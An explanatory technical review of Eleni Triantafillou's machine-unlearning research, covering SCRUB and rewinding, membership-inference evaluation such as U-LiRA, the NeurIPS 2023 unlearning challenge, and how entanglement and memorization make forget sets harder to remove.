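# Eleni Triantafillou's research on machine unlearning: methods, evaluation and limits

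## What machine unlearning is, and how SCRUB does it

Machine unlearning removes what a trained model learned from certain training data, without retraining the model from scratch. Part of the demand for it is legal. *SoK*, a survey of 187 works by Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), points to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's privacy statutes, which let people demand the deletion of their data. Deleting a photograph from a company's servers does not change an image classifier that has already learned from it. Other uses have little to do with privacy. For example, a developer may discover after training that some labels were wrong or that somebody planted poisoned examples.

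Eleni Triantafillou is a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind in London who received her doctorate from the University of Toronto in 2021. Her papers up to 2021 were mainly about few-shot learning, which is teaching a model a new category from a handful of examples. Since 2023 most of them have been about unlearning, which also aims to change a trained network efficiently.

### The retrained model as the standard

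Suppose a developer trains a classifier, the *original model*, on a dataset $D$ and then has to remove some of the examples. The examples to remove form the *forget set*, $D_f$, and the rest form the *retain set*, $D_r$. Training a new model on the retain set alone would produce the *retrained model*, which the forget set could not have influenced.

For that reason, researchers judge other methods against the retrained model, and they call retraining *exact unlearning*. They hope to avoid it in practice because training a large model takes a lot of compute and deletion requests keep arriving. A partial solution is to divide the training data among several sub-models and retrain only those that used the deleted data. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are we making progress in unlearning?* that if the forget set is scattered across all the pieces, every sub-model must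 be retrained, and that the combined model may perform worse than a single one. Most recent work has therefore gone into *approximate unlearning*, which uses little compute to adjust the original model's weights until it resembles the retrained model.

What counts as resembling takes some care. Training involves chance: a random seed fixes the starting weights and the order in which the examples arrive, so two honest retrainings on the same data end with different weights. Comparing one unlearned model with one retrained model therefore tells little. The useful comparison is between the whole spread of models that each procedure produces over many seeds. Triantafillou and colleagues put this in a definition that borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical standard for limiting what a computation reveals about any one person. Write $A$ for the training algorithm and $U$ for the unlearning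 algorithm. Then $U$ achieves $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning if, for every set $R$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[A(D_r) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D), D_f, D) \in R] + \delta$$

$$\Pr[U(A(D), D_f, D) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D_r) \in R] + \delta.$$

For any property a model might have, the unlearned model must have it about as often as the retrained model does. The number $\varepsilon$ limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and $\delta$ is a small extra allowance. Suppose $\delta = 0$ and half of all retrained models have some property. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, between about 45% and 55% of unlearned models must have it too, so the two kinds of model are close to indistinguishable. With $\varepsilon = 3$, the permitted range is about 2.5% to 97.5%, which guarantees almost nothing. When both numbers are zero, the two distributions are identical and the unlearning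 is exact. For approximate methods on deep networks, researchers generally can't get $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ from theory, so they have to estimate them by experiment.

Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023) recount two objections to this standard in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*. The first is a theoretical result that training on two datasets with no examples in common can give arbitrarily similar weights, so arriving at the right weights does not prove that the influence of the data is gone. A definition that compares whole procedures, like the one above, partly answers this objection. The second is harder to answer. Retraining with different settings gives a different distribution of models, so a method can fail to match one particular retrained model and still have forgotten the data. Whether data counts as forgotten therefore always depends on the chosen training recipe.

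Many tests of unlearning rely on *membership inference attacks*, which use a model's outputs to infer whether a given example was in its training data. Here, the attacker tries to distinguish examples the model has forgotten from examples it was never trained on.

### How SCRUB works

SCRUB (short for "SCalable Remembering and Unlearning unBound") is the method that Kurmanji and colleagues proposed in the same 2023 paper. Meghdad Kurmanji of the University of Warwick is its first author and Triantafillou its last. It uses two copies of one network. The "teacher" is the original model, and its weights stay frozen throughout. The "student" begins as an exact copy of the teacher and is the only one that changes. On the retain set, training keeps the student's outputs close to the teacher's. On the forget set, it drives them apart. (One sentence of the paper has the student obey the teacher on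 the forget set. That is a slip, as the equations show: it should read "retain set".)

The method needs a measure of how far apart the two networks are on a given image. SCRUB uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the teacher gives class $k$ the probability $p_k$ and the student gives it $q_k$, the distance on image $x$ is

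$$d(x) = \sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

If there are two classes and the teacher's probabilities are (0.9, 0.1) while the student's are (0.5, 0.5), the distance is $0.9 \ln 1.8 + 0.1 \ln 0.2$, or $0.529 - 0.161$, which is about 0.37. At the start of unlearning, the student is a copy of the teacher, so the distance is zero. If the student's probabilities change to (0.1, 0.9), the distance is about 1.76. The distance grows without limit as the student's probability for the teacher's most likely class approaches zero.

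The simplest approach is to only maximise this distance on the forget set. When Kurmanji and colleagues tried this, the student got worse on the forget set, but also on the retain set and on validation images. The model uses the same weights for every image, so an update that ruins its output for an image of one dog tends to ruin its output for images of other dogs.

Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) later made this more precise in *Ascent Fails to Forget*. They studied gradient ascent, which changes the weights to increase the model's error on the forget set, and they blame its failures on the statistical dependence between the forget and retain sets. The clearest case is a forget set drawn at random. The retrained model has never seen those images, so it should do about as well on them as on a test set. For a forget set of 1,000 images, their bound puts the chance that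 the two accuracies differ by five points or more at about 1.3%. A method that drives accuracy on those images far below test accuracy is therefore moving away from the retrained model. In a simplified logistic-regression setting, they also proved that adding ordinary training on the retain set does not always fix the problem. The solution this procedure approaches can lie on the opposite side of the original model from the retrained one, so that leaving the model alone would be better. Their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, mostly agree with the theory, with runs that either barely changed the model or broke it. These results concern ascent methods, not SCRUB, though the researchers say SCRUB faces similar underlying challenges.

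SCRUB's answer to the damage is to add two terms that protect the retain set. The full objective, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

$$\frac{\alpha}{N_r}\sum_{x \in D_r} d(x) \;+\; \frac{\gamma}{N_r}\sum_{(x,y) \in D_r} \ell(x, y) \;-\; \frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{x \in D_f} d(x),$$

where $N_r$ and $N_f$ are the numbers of examples in the two sets. The first term keeps the student near the teacher on the retain set. The second is the ordinary classification loss $\ell$ on the same images with their correct labels $y$. The third carries a minus sign, so it rewards distance from the teacher on the forget set. The weights $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are for the developer to choose. To see how the terms trade off, set $\alpha = 1$, ignore the classification loss, and imagine one retained image and one forgotten image, both of which the teacher scores (0.9, 0.1). If the student drifts to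 (0.5, 0.5) on both, the first and third terms cancel and it has gained nothing. If it drifts only on the forgotten image, the objective falls by 0.37.

Minimising the whole loss at once was difficult because the two goals interfere and the loss oscillates. SCRUB therefore alternates between one pass over the forget set, which pushes the student away from the teacher (a "max-step"), and one pass over the retain set, which pulls it back (a "min-step"). After the last max-step, it can add further min-steps to repair any remaining harm to performance on the retain set. Training stops when error on the forget set has risen without harming performance on the retain set. To remove an entire class of CIFAR-10 from a ResNet, a common type of image network, Kurmanji and colleagues used only two max-steps and three min-steps.

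They also tested SCRUB with parts of the procedure missing. With too few max-steps, the error on the forget set fell again during the repair. Without the final min-steps, even a longer run never reached a good balance between forgetting and accuracy. Lowering the learning rate during training was crucial for controlling the oscillation. The choice of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ mattered much less, and the error on the retain set stayed low for values from 0.1 to 3.

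In the same paper, Kurmanji and colleagues introduced NegGrad+, a simpler alternative with no teacher, and recommended it as a baseline. It fine-tunes the original model on both sets at once, minimising $\beta$ times the average loss on the retain set minus $(1-\beta)$ times the average loss on the forget set. In the larger experiments $\beta$ was 0.9999, so the forget set had about a ten-thousandth of the weight. Small values of $\beta$ made training diverge quickly.

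### Three meanings of forgetting, and rewinding

Kurmanji and colleagues argue that a model's ideal error on data it has forgotten depends on why someone wanted the data removed, and they distinguish three cases.

When the aim is to remove a bias, the error on the forget set should be as high as possible, because the labels in that set represent behaviour the developer never wants to see again. When the aim is to correct mislabelled data, the test is whether the model stops confusing the classes with mixed-up labels when it is given new images. When the aim is privacy, the error on the forget set should match the retrained model's. Removing a bias and protecting privacy therefore require different errors on the forget set, so no single setting of a method can be best for both. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) later argued that the word "unlearning" covers two different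 problems.

The privacy case is the least intuitive, because a very high error on the forgotten images looks like thorough forgetting but can suggest that they were deleted. A model normally does fairly well on images it has never seen, because it has learned from similar ones. If it gets about three in ten unseen images of some class wrong, but seven in ten of the forgotten ones, an unusually bad answer is a clue that the image was once in the training data and that somebody asked for its removal.

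By design SCRUB pushes the error up, so for privacy it needs a correction. Kurmanji and colleagues call theirs *rewinding*, and it takes four steps:

1. Put together a validation set with the same make-up as the forget set. If the forget set holds only images of one class, so does the validation set.
2. Run SCRUB as usual and save a copy of the student after every epoch.
3. At the end, measure the student's error on the validation set. The student never trained on these images, so this error estimates how a model does on such images when it has to rely on generalisation alone.
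4. Go back to the saved copy whose error on the forget set is closest to that figure.

The retrained model would give a better reference point, but unlearning is meant to avoid retraining. Rewinding instead takes its reference point from images the developer already has. It can only lower the error on the forget set, so if SCRUB stops early and that error is still too low, there is no better copy of the model to go back to.

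### What the 2023 experiments found

Kurmanji and colleagues tested SCRUB on CIFAR-10 and on Lacuna-10, a set of photographs of ten celebrities. They used two small image networks, ResNet-18 and All-CNN, and ran each main experiment with three random seeds. The forget set was a whole class in some runs and only 100 images from one class in others ("selective" unlearning). They also ran a smaller version with five classes and 100 training images per class, so that they could include slower methods.

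SCRUB got its best results in the mislabelling experiment. The forget set was 100 images from the five-class version of CIFAR-10, 50 from each of two classes, with the two classes' labels swapped. With ResNet, the original model misclassified 56.0% of test images from these classes. Retraining reduced this to 24.0%, SCRUB to 19.0%, and NegGrad+ only to 47.5%. With All-CNN, however, the retrained model had a lower error than SCRUB (19.0% against 26.0%), and three seeds on so little data leave wide error bars, so the results don't establish that SCRUB beats retraining. SCRUB was the only approximate method in the comparison that cleared up most of the confusion with both networks.

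SCRUB's results are more mixed for bias removal, which calls for maximal error on the forget set. In selective unlearning on CIFAR-10 with ResNet, SCRUB raised that error from zero to 70.3%, compared with 53.7% for NegGrad+, and lost less accuracy on test images. With All-CNN, SCRUB reached only 29.3% and NegGrad+ reached 45.3%, though NegGrad+ again lost more test accuracy. In the selective runs on Lacuna-10, SCRUB's forget-set error was under 5% with either network.

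For privacy, the basic attack works as follows. The attacker collects the model's losses on forgotten images and on test images of the same class, fits a simple classifier to some of them, and tries to sort the rest. An accuracy of 50% means that the attacker is guessing. These are the averages for selective unlearning on CIFAR-10 with ResNet:

| Model | Error on forget set (%) | Error on test set (%) | Attack accuracy (%) |
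|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0 | 17.4 | 65.3 |
| Retrained | 29.3 | 17.4 | 54.0 |
| NegGrad+ | 45.3 | 21.7 | 66.7 |
| SCRUB | 71.7 | 17.0 | 78.0 |
| SCRUB with rewinding | 19.3 | 17.5 | 58.7 |

Without rewinding, SCRUB made the forgotten images easier to pick out than they had been before unlearning. Rewinding removed most of the problem. The remaining gap to the retrained model is under five points, which is hard to distinguish from noise with 100 forgotten images and three seeds. The rewound model's error on the forget set averaged 19.3%, but the standard deviation across seeds was 14.6 points, so some runs were well away from the target. When the forget set was a whole class, rewinding changed nothing, and nothing needed fixing. A retrained model that never saw a class gets every image of it wrong, so an error of 100% doesn't help an attacker. The basic attack is weak by the standards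 of privacy research, and the paper also includes a stronger one.

SCRUB was between five and eight times as fast as retraining on CIFAR-10, and two to three times as fast on Lacuna-10.

Kurmanji and colleagues acknowledge that SCRUB has no theoretical guarantee, so nobody can prove that a particular run removed what it should have, and they advise caution and auditing wherever it is used. Balancing its two opposing objectives remains difficult and sometimes unstable. The networks and datasets were small, partly to allow comparison with older, slower methods. The largest experiment used a network of almost 138 million parameters on a hundred-class dataset. SCRUB's test accuracy stayed close to the retrained model's, but when the forget set was a whole class, the attack's accuracy against the retrained model had a standard deviation of 34 points, which makes the privacy figures close to useless.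 The experiments also left out data augmentation, the usual practice of varying the training images slightly, so the original models overfitted more than a good modern classifier would. This made membership easier to detect even before unlearning.

Later benchmarks use SCRUB as a standard baseline more often than they rank it first. In *Deep Unlearn*, Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024) ran 18 methods on nine combinations of dataset and network, tuning each method separately. Ten methods ranked above SCRUB for staying close to the retrained model's accuracy and eleven for resisting a basic attack, with NegGrad+ slightly ahead of it on both. In the audit reported in *SMI* (2026), SCRUB did best of three approximate methods but fell well short of retraining. In *RULER*, Cosma and Finke (2026) worked with tables of records instead of images and found no statistically significant difference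 between SCRUB and plain gradient ascent or fine-tuning. By November 2026, SCRUB was also being used beyond classifiers. *Deletion You Can Check* (2026) audits it on language models, along with two other approximate methods.

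## How to test whether a model has forgotten

One way to test whether a model has forgotten certain images is to see whether an attacker can distinguish them from images the model never saw. If the attacker does no better than guessing, that is good evidence of forgetting only if the attack was strong, because a weak attack can fail even when the model hasn't forgotten the images. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), including Triantafillou, argue in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* that most earlier work used weak attacks and so overestimated how much privacy unlearning provides.

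They criticise what they call *population attacks*, which apply one decision rule to every example. The basic attack in the SCRUB paper is one, since it sorts all the images with a single classifier. But images differ in difficulty. A model might give the right label 95% confidence for a clear photograph of a dog and only 30% for a strange one, without having trained on either. If its confidence for the strange photograph is 70% after unlearning, it probably trained on that photograph. A single cut-off would miss this, because 70% is still lower than the confidence for an ordinary photograph that the model never saw. A *per-example attack* instead works out what confidence is normal for each image.

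### How U-LiRA works

The best-known per-example attack is LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack, which Carlini and colleagues published in 2022 to detect ordinary training data. Kurmanji and colleagues adapted it to unlearning in the SCRUB paper and believed they were the first to do so. Hayes and colleagues call their own version U-LiRA. To test whether a model has forgotten one image, the attacker does the following:

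1. Draw a dataset that includes the image, train a model on it, and run the unlearning method to remove the image.
2. Train a second model on the same dataset without the image.
3. Record the confidence $p$ that each model gives the correct label, rescaled as $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A confidence of 50% becomes 0 and one of 88% becomes about 2.
4. Repeat this many times. The models trained along the way are called *shadow models*.
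5. Fit one bell curve to the values from models that forgot the image and another to the values from models that never saw it.
6. Measure the same value $o$ on the model under test, and compare the heights of the two curves at that point.

If the "forgotten" curve has mean $\mu_1$ and standard deviation $\sigma_1$, and the "never seen" curve has $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$, the probability that the model has forgotten the image is

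$$\frac{\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)}{\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)+\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_0,\sigma_0^2)},$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of the bell curve. Suppose the curves are centred on 2 (forgotten) and 0 (never seen), both with a standard deviation of 1, and the observed value is 1.5. Leaving out a factor common to both, the heights are $e^{-0.125} \approx 0.88$ and $e^{-1.125} \approx 0.32$, so the probability of "forgotten" is about 0.73. With these two curves the attacker would be right about 84% of the time. After perfect unlearning the curves would coincide, and the answer would always be one half.

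U-LiRA assumes that the attacker knows the training procedure and has access to similar data, but few outsiders would meet both conditions. Hayes and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that a privacy test should approximate the strongest possible attacker.

### What the stronger attack found

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. From each network they removed 40 different forget sets, one at a time, each containing 200 random images from a single class. This produced 10,240 unlearned models for every method tested. Half served as shadow models and half as targets. Each image in the class had 128 shadow models that had forgotten it and 128 that had never seen it.

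Before unlearning, the usual population attack and U-LiRA were about equally good, with accuracies over 78%. U-LiRA was more accurate after unlearning with either of the two methods that resisted attack best, SCRUB and a method that pushes many of the network's weights towards zero. The paper's introduction reports accuracies under 60% for the usual attack and over 70% for U-LiRA. But the results section reports under 55% for the usual attack and says U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large, which would put U-LiRA at 65% or less. By either set of figures, the usual attack found at most half of the leak that U-LiRA found, even though it had the advantage of learning from the model it was attacking.

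The two attacks ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order. An attack that takes little compute may therefore be enough to choose between two methods, but it can't show that the better one protects privacy.

Averages also don't show what happens to individual images. With every method, some of the forgotten images were easier to identify after unlearning than before. Privacy leakage also rose for over half of the retained examples with SCRUB and the sparsity method, and for nearly 70% with NegGrad+. Hayes and colleagues think this is because many methods fine-tune on the retain set, which makes the model overfit to it. If so, a company that honours one customer's deletion request could make other customers' data easier to detect.

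Chance also affects the test's result. Hayes and colleagues produced 100 models that had forgotten one image and differed only in the order of the data. U-LiRA's average probability for "forgotten" was above 0.9, but it still misclassified ten of the models.

They ran a similar comparison on PaLM 2 S, a Google language model. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary prompts and responses plus 300 added examples: 100 random strings, 100 pairs that revealed private details such as a named person's salary, and 100 pairs with false or adversarial answers. The model memorised all 300. They trained 20 models this way and 20 without the added examples. Then they tried to remove one group of 100 at a time, using either gradient ascent on that group or further training on data the model was allowed to keep. For the private details and the false answers, U-LiRA's accuracy stayed at roughly 80% or higher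 throughout. The random strings were hardest to detect after two passes of unlearning, but by the tenth pass the attack was as accurate as it had been at the start. By then the model assigned the strings a far lower probability than a model that had not been trained on them would. The fitted curves are rough because only ten models of each kind served as shadow models, but the leak was large.

SCRUB's rewinding step is meant to prevent this kind of overshoot, but it chooses one stopping point for the whole forget set. Hayes and colleagues gave each random string its own stopping point. They stopped unlearning a string once the model assigned it a probability no higher than a model that hadn't been trained on it did. Many of the strings kept getting less likely anyway, because unlearning the others still changed the shared weights. U-LiRA's accuracy was still over 75%.

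U-LiRA can also underestimate leakage, because its bell curves fit badly when the values form two humps or a long tail. In an artificial two-hump example, U-LiRA was correct about 58% of the time, while a version that followed the actual shape of the data was correct nearly 80% of the time. So a low U-LiRA score doesn't prove that a model has forgotten.

Two later papers build on this approach. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, present an attack called RULI that explicitly models the unlearning process. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (2024) introduces U-LiRA+, which audits language models with deliberately mislabelled examples. The auditor adds these to the training data, then applies the unlearning method to remove them. A model is unlikely to produce a wrong label unless it trained on it,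 so these examples are the easiest to detect. U-LiRA+ still detected the removed texts with very high confidence after unlearning. This is a worst case by design, and ordinary text may be harder to detect. The same paper finds that attackers can learn more about the deleted text by comparing a model's answers before and after unlearning.

### The NeurIPS 2023 challenge

Triantafillou and colleagues organised a public competition in which they scored entries with a per-example test. It ran on Kaggle from September to November 2023 as part of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and drew 1,121 teams. The organisers trained a ResNet-18 to predict a person's age group from a photograph of their face, then imagined that some of the people had asked for their data to be deleted. The forget set was about 2% the size of the training set, and nobody had photographs in both the forget set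 and the retain set. Entrants submitted code without seeing the data, the models or the details of the attacks. The code had to unlearn 512 times within eight hours. That allowed just under a minute per run, roughly a fifth of the time retraining takes.

The score estimates $\varepsilon$ from the definition of unlearning given earlier, separately for each forgotten photograph. The organisers took the rescaled confidence from 512 unlearned models and 512 retrained ones, and tried many simple rules for telling the two groups apart. Some rules use a single cut-off. Others use two and assign everything between them to the group with the narrower spread, which helps when both groups have the same centre. Each rule has a false positive rate (how often it takes an unlearned model for a retrained one) and a false negative rate (the reverse). If a method satisfies the definition, no rule can make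 both rates small:

$$\text{FPR} + e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FNR} \ge 1-\delta, \qquad \text{FNR} + e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} \ge 1-\delta.$$

Solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the estimate

$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \max\left\{\ln\frac{1-\delta-\text{FPR}}{\text{FNR}},\; \ln\frac{1-\delta-\text{FNR}}{\text{FPR}}\right\}.$$

The final estimate $\hat{\varepsilon}$ comes from the rule that gives the highest value, since good unlearning has to withstand the best attack. Suppose $\delta$ is close to 0 and the best rule has a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.2. The two logarithms are $\ln 4.5 \approx 1.50$ and $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$, so $\hat{\varepsilon}$ is the larger of them, about 2.08.

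The organisers then sorted the estimates into bins of width 0.5 and gave each photograph $2/2^n$ points, where $n$ is its bin number. An estimate below 0.5 gets a full point, while one of 2.08 falls in the fifth bin and gets 2/32, or about 0.06 points. The bins here are numbered from 1, as in the paper's text; the printed formula numbers them from 0, which would double every score. The forgetting score is the average over the forget set. The final score is the forgetting score multiplied by the ratio of the unlearned model's accuracy to the retrained model's on the retain set, and by the same ratio on the test set. A method that keeps 95% of the retrained model's accuracy on both sets loses about a tenth of its score.

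Most of the submitted methods first erase and then repair. Some entries erased by resetting chosen layers or weights to fresh starting values, and others by adding random noise. One leading entry pushed the model's predictions on forgotten photographs towards uniform guesses, then made them as different as possible from its predictions on retained photographs. Most entries then repaired the damage by training the model again on the retain set. The entry called Sebastian erased the most, pruning the 99% of weights with the smallest values before fine-tuning. It had the best forgetting score but also the largest penalty for reduced accuracy. Because it keeps so few of the original model's weights, this method comes close to retraining.

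After the competition, Triantafillou and colleagues compared seven of the top entries with existing methods, using twice as many models and a more careful version of the test. Several entries beat the existing methods, including SCRUB, on both forgetting and the final score. SCRUB kept its accuracy high but had a low forgetting score.

They also checked the field's most common shortcut, the *accuracy gap*, which is the difference between the unlearned and the retrained model's accuracy on the forget set. It tracked their forgetting score poorly, and methods with similar gaps often had very different scores. The gap is zero when both models get the same number of forgotten images right, even if they get different ones right or differ widely in confidence. The ranking in *Deep Unlearn*, where SCRUB came out in the middle, relied on closeness in accuracy and on a basic attack, so it is weak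 evidence of how well SCRUB would resist a strong one.

Triantafillou and colleagues also tested the entries on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits and letters in 62 classes, which they cut to the same size as the face dataset. Only some entries still beat the existing methods. Sebastian was by far the best when every method kept its old settings. With light tuning, an older method that fine-tunes on random labels for the forget set overtook some of the top entries. In their small search, the researchers found no settings that worked for one leading entry. More tuning could change the ranking.

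### What a careful test costs, and what it should compare

One objection to the competition's results is that the entrants spent weeks improving this particular score. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that this gave them an advantage over the older methods, which researchers may have built for uses where another measure matters more. To compensate, they tuned the older methods on the same score, but they mostly tried three values for each of three settings, a small search compared with the competition's 1,923 submissions.

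The amount of compute the test needs is a more serious problem. The full version trains 1,024 fresh models of each kind and repeats this 20 times to get error bars, for a total of 20,480 original models and as many retrained ones. Triantafillou and colleagues concede that there is no point in unlearning if the test it requires takes much more compute than retraining. They answer that a developer may not need to repeat the test for every deletion if the method performs predictably on new data. The mixed results on FEMNIST suggest that developers can't yet assume this. More encouragingly, training 1,024 models of each kind once and reusing them in all 20 repetitions left the ranking unchanged. The version that needs the least compute, which the competition used, starts every unlearning run from the same original model, and it underestimated one of the leading entries.

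Other researchers have reduced the computation in different ways. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) describes the step-by-step form of U-LiRA as infeasible in most cases because it retrains many times for each example. The paper instead uses a version that shares models between examples. *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* (2025) reduces the usual 512 shadow models to two, one trained with the example and one without, and obtains the spread of values from slightly altered copies of the example. However, two models can't show how much results vary between training runs, and Hayes and colleagues found that this variation matters. *SMI* estimates a single proportion for the whole forget set, so it can't identify which people remain exposed.

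All these tests are open to the earlier objection about retraining with different settings. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (Ribero, Schrab and Gretton, 2026) shows that this objection matters in practice. Ribero and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and used several simple unlearning methods to remove ten random images. Triantafillou advised them on this experiment. They used a *two-sample test*, which takes outputs from many unlearned and many retrained models and checks whether the two groups differ by more than a chosen $\varepsilon$ allows. They also ran the test on models retrained without the ten images but with half as many training steps or a different batch size, which a useful test should pass.

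They then tried a *three-sample test*, which adds the original model and rejects an unlearning method only if its models are closer to the original than to the retrained one. The table gives the share of runs in which each test rejected the method:

| Method | Two-sample test, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ (%) | Three-sample test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 100 | 100 |
| Pruning | 10 | 100 |
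| Selective synaptic dampening | 10 | 100 |
| Random labels | 0 | 0 |
| Retraining, half as many steps | 100 | 0 |
| Retraining, different batch size | 40 | 0 |

The two-sample test always rejected the shorter retraining, even though it is a valid way to unlearn, and usually passed pruning and selective synaptic dampening (a method that shrinks the weights most closely tied to the forget set). The three-sample test passed both kinds of retraining and rejected pruning and dampening every time. Ribero and colleagues used simplified versions of the unlearning methods, so the table isn't a ranking of those methods.

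However, a model that has moved only slightly more than halfway from the original to the retrained one would pass the three-sample test, and it could still reveal a good deal about the deleted images. A better test might check whether the unlearned model matches what any valid retraining could have produced, but Ribero and colleagues say that nobody yet has a practical way to do this.

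## Why some data are harder to unlearn than others

Most of the experiments described so far drew the forget set at random or from a single class. Averages over such sets can hide large differences, because a model depends on some training images much more than on others. In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) looked for properties that predict how hard a forget set is to remove. Eleni Triantafillou was joint senior author with Peter Triantafillou of the University of Warwick. The team concluded that unlearning gets harder when the network represents the forget set and the retain set similarly (*entanglement*), and when the model has memorized the examples it must forget.

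To compare forget sets, they needed a single measure of success. Their *tug-of-war score* takes the gaps in accuracy between the unlearned and the retrained model on the forget set, the retain set and the test set, and combines them:

$$\text{ToW} = (1-\Delta_f)(1-\Delta_r)(1-\Delta_t).$$

A perfect match scores 1. If the gaps are 0.10, 0.02 and 0.03, the score is $0.90 \times 0.98 \times 0.97$, or about 0.86. The gaps are absolute values, so forgetting too much lowers the score as much as forgetting too little.

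### Entanglement

Before its last layer picks a class, an image network turns each picture into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Pictures that the network treats as similar have embeddings that lie close together. Zhao and colleagues expected that if the two sets overlap there, erasing one would damage the other. Their entanglement score divides the spread within the sets by the distance between them:

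$$\text{ES} = \frac{\frac{1}{N_r}\sum_{i \in D_r}\lVert\phi_i-\mu_r\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{j \in D_f}\lVert\phi_j-\mu_f\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{2}\left(\lVert\mu_r-\mu\rVert^2+\lVert\mu_f-\mu\rVert^2\right)}.$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the embedding of image $i$, $\mu_r$ and $\mu_f$ are the average embeddings of the retain and forget sets, and $\mu$ is the average over all the training data. If two sets of equal size lie on a single line, each with a variance of 1, and their averages are −2 and 2, the score is 2/4, or 0.5. If the averages are instead −0.1 and 0.1, the score is 2/0.01, or 200.

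The formula doesn't show how to build a forget set with a chosen score, so Zhao and colleagues ranked the 45,000 CIFAR-10 images they trained on by how far each image's embedding was from the average embedding. They used the 3,000 farthest images as the low-entanglement forget set and took the medium and high sets, also 3,000 images each, from further down the ranking. The entanglement scores of the low, medium and high sets were about 310, 1,077 and 1,612, respectively.

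Every method did worse on the high set than on the low one, though some only slightly. The tug-of-war score fell from 0.944 to 0.920 for SCRUB and from 0.952 to 0.908 for fine-tuning on the retain set. Relabelling methods, which train the model on wrong labels for the forget set, did worst. Random relabelling fell from 0.767 to 0.443. SalUn, which also relabels but changes only the weights most sensitive to the forget set, fell from 0.783 to 0.618.

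SalUn's low score on the high set came from *over-forgetting*, which means that the model does worse on the forgotten images than if it had never seen them. Its accuracy on the forget set was 40.7%, compared with 77.3% for the retrained model. Zhao and colleagues suggest that when relabelling forces a forgotten image into the wrong class, it also moves nearby retained images and so lowers accuracy on the retain set. Their detailed results don't show this for SalUn, which had a retain accuracy of 99.97%, or about 14 errors in 42,000 images. Random relabelling did lose about eight points on the retain set, but its accuracy on the forget set was about 46 points below the retrained model's.

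Unlearning did damage neighbours in other experiments. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) compares unlearned and retrained models one example at a time. When gradient ascent or random relabelling was used to unlearn the nines in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the harm to the remaining digits was localized rather than evenly spread. Average accuracy on the retained data can easily hide this pattern.

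### Memorization

A model will usually recognise an ordinary picture of a dog whether or not it trained on that picture. It gets a very odd or mislabelled picture "right" only if the picture and its label were in the training data. Vitaly Feldman's *memorization score* (2020) measures the difference:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr_{f \sim A(D)}[f(x_i)=y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{f \sim A(D \setminus i)}[f(x_i)=y_i].$$

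The first term is how often models trained on the whole dataset give image $x_i$ its label $y_i$, and the second is how often models trained without that image do. If these rates are 95% and 20%, the score is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75.

The second term also roughly predicts how a retrained model will behave. If the score is close to zero, the original and retrained models get the image right about equally often, so there is almost nothing to unlearn. If it is high, the original model gets the image right and the retrained model usually gets it wrong, so unlearning has to change the answer. The prediction is only rough because the score measures the effect of leaving out one image at a time, while unlearning removes thousands together.

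Zhao and colleagues built three forget sets from CIFAR-10: the 3,000 images with the lowest scores, the 3,000 closest to 0.5 and the 3,000 with the highest. These are the tug-of-war scores:

| Method | Low memorization | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.988 | 0.723 | 0.231 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.933 | 0.884 | 0.760 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.965 | 0.831 | 0.661 |
| SalUn | 0.774 | 0.758 | 0.886 |
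| Random labels | 0.709 | 0.548 | 0.877 |

On the low set, doing nothing beat every method in the table. On the high set it was useless, and the relabelling methods, which had been the worst on the low set, were the best. Over-forgetting again explains the difference. A retrained model gets most barely memorized images right, so a method that makes the unlearned model fail on them moves it away from the target. The retrained model fails on most highly memorized images, so causing failures there moves the unlearned model closer to the target. Zhao and colleagues call this an inverse trend, but it isn't steady, since both relabelling methods did worst on the medium set.

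Other researchers have used the idea to make tests harder. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025), for example, uses memorization scores to build forget sets with different levels of difficulty.

### Splitting the forget set

A real forget set would probably contain both ordinary and unusual examples, so no single method would suit all of it. Zhao and colleagues' answer is RUM, the Refined-Unlearning Meta-algorithm:

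1. Split the forget set into groups with similar memorization scores.
2. Choose a method for each group. For barely memorized examples, the choice can be to do nothing.
3. Unlearn the groups one after another, starting each time from the model that the previous step produced. Groups still waiting their turn count as part of the retain set.

They tested RUM on a forget set of 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 1,000 from each level of memorization. Full RUM applied no unlearning method to the low group, and used fine-tuning for the medium group and SalUn for the high group. They also ran single methods in three ways: on the whole forget set at once, on three random groups in sequence, and on the three memorization groups in sequence.

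| Method | Whole set | Random groups | Memorization groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.849 | 0.712 | 0.937 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.802 | 0.632 | 0.879 |
| SalUn | 0.731 | 0.727 | 0.887 |
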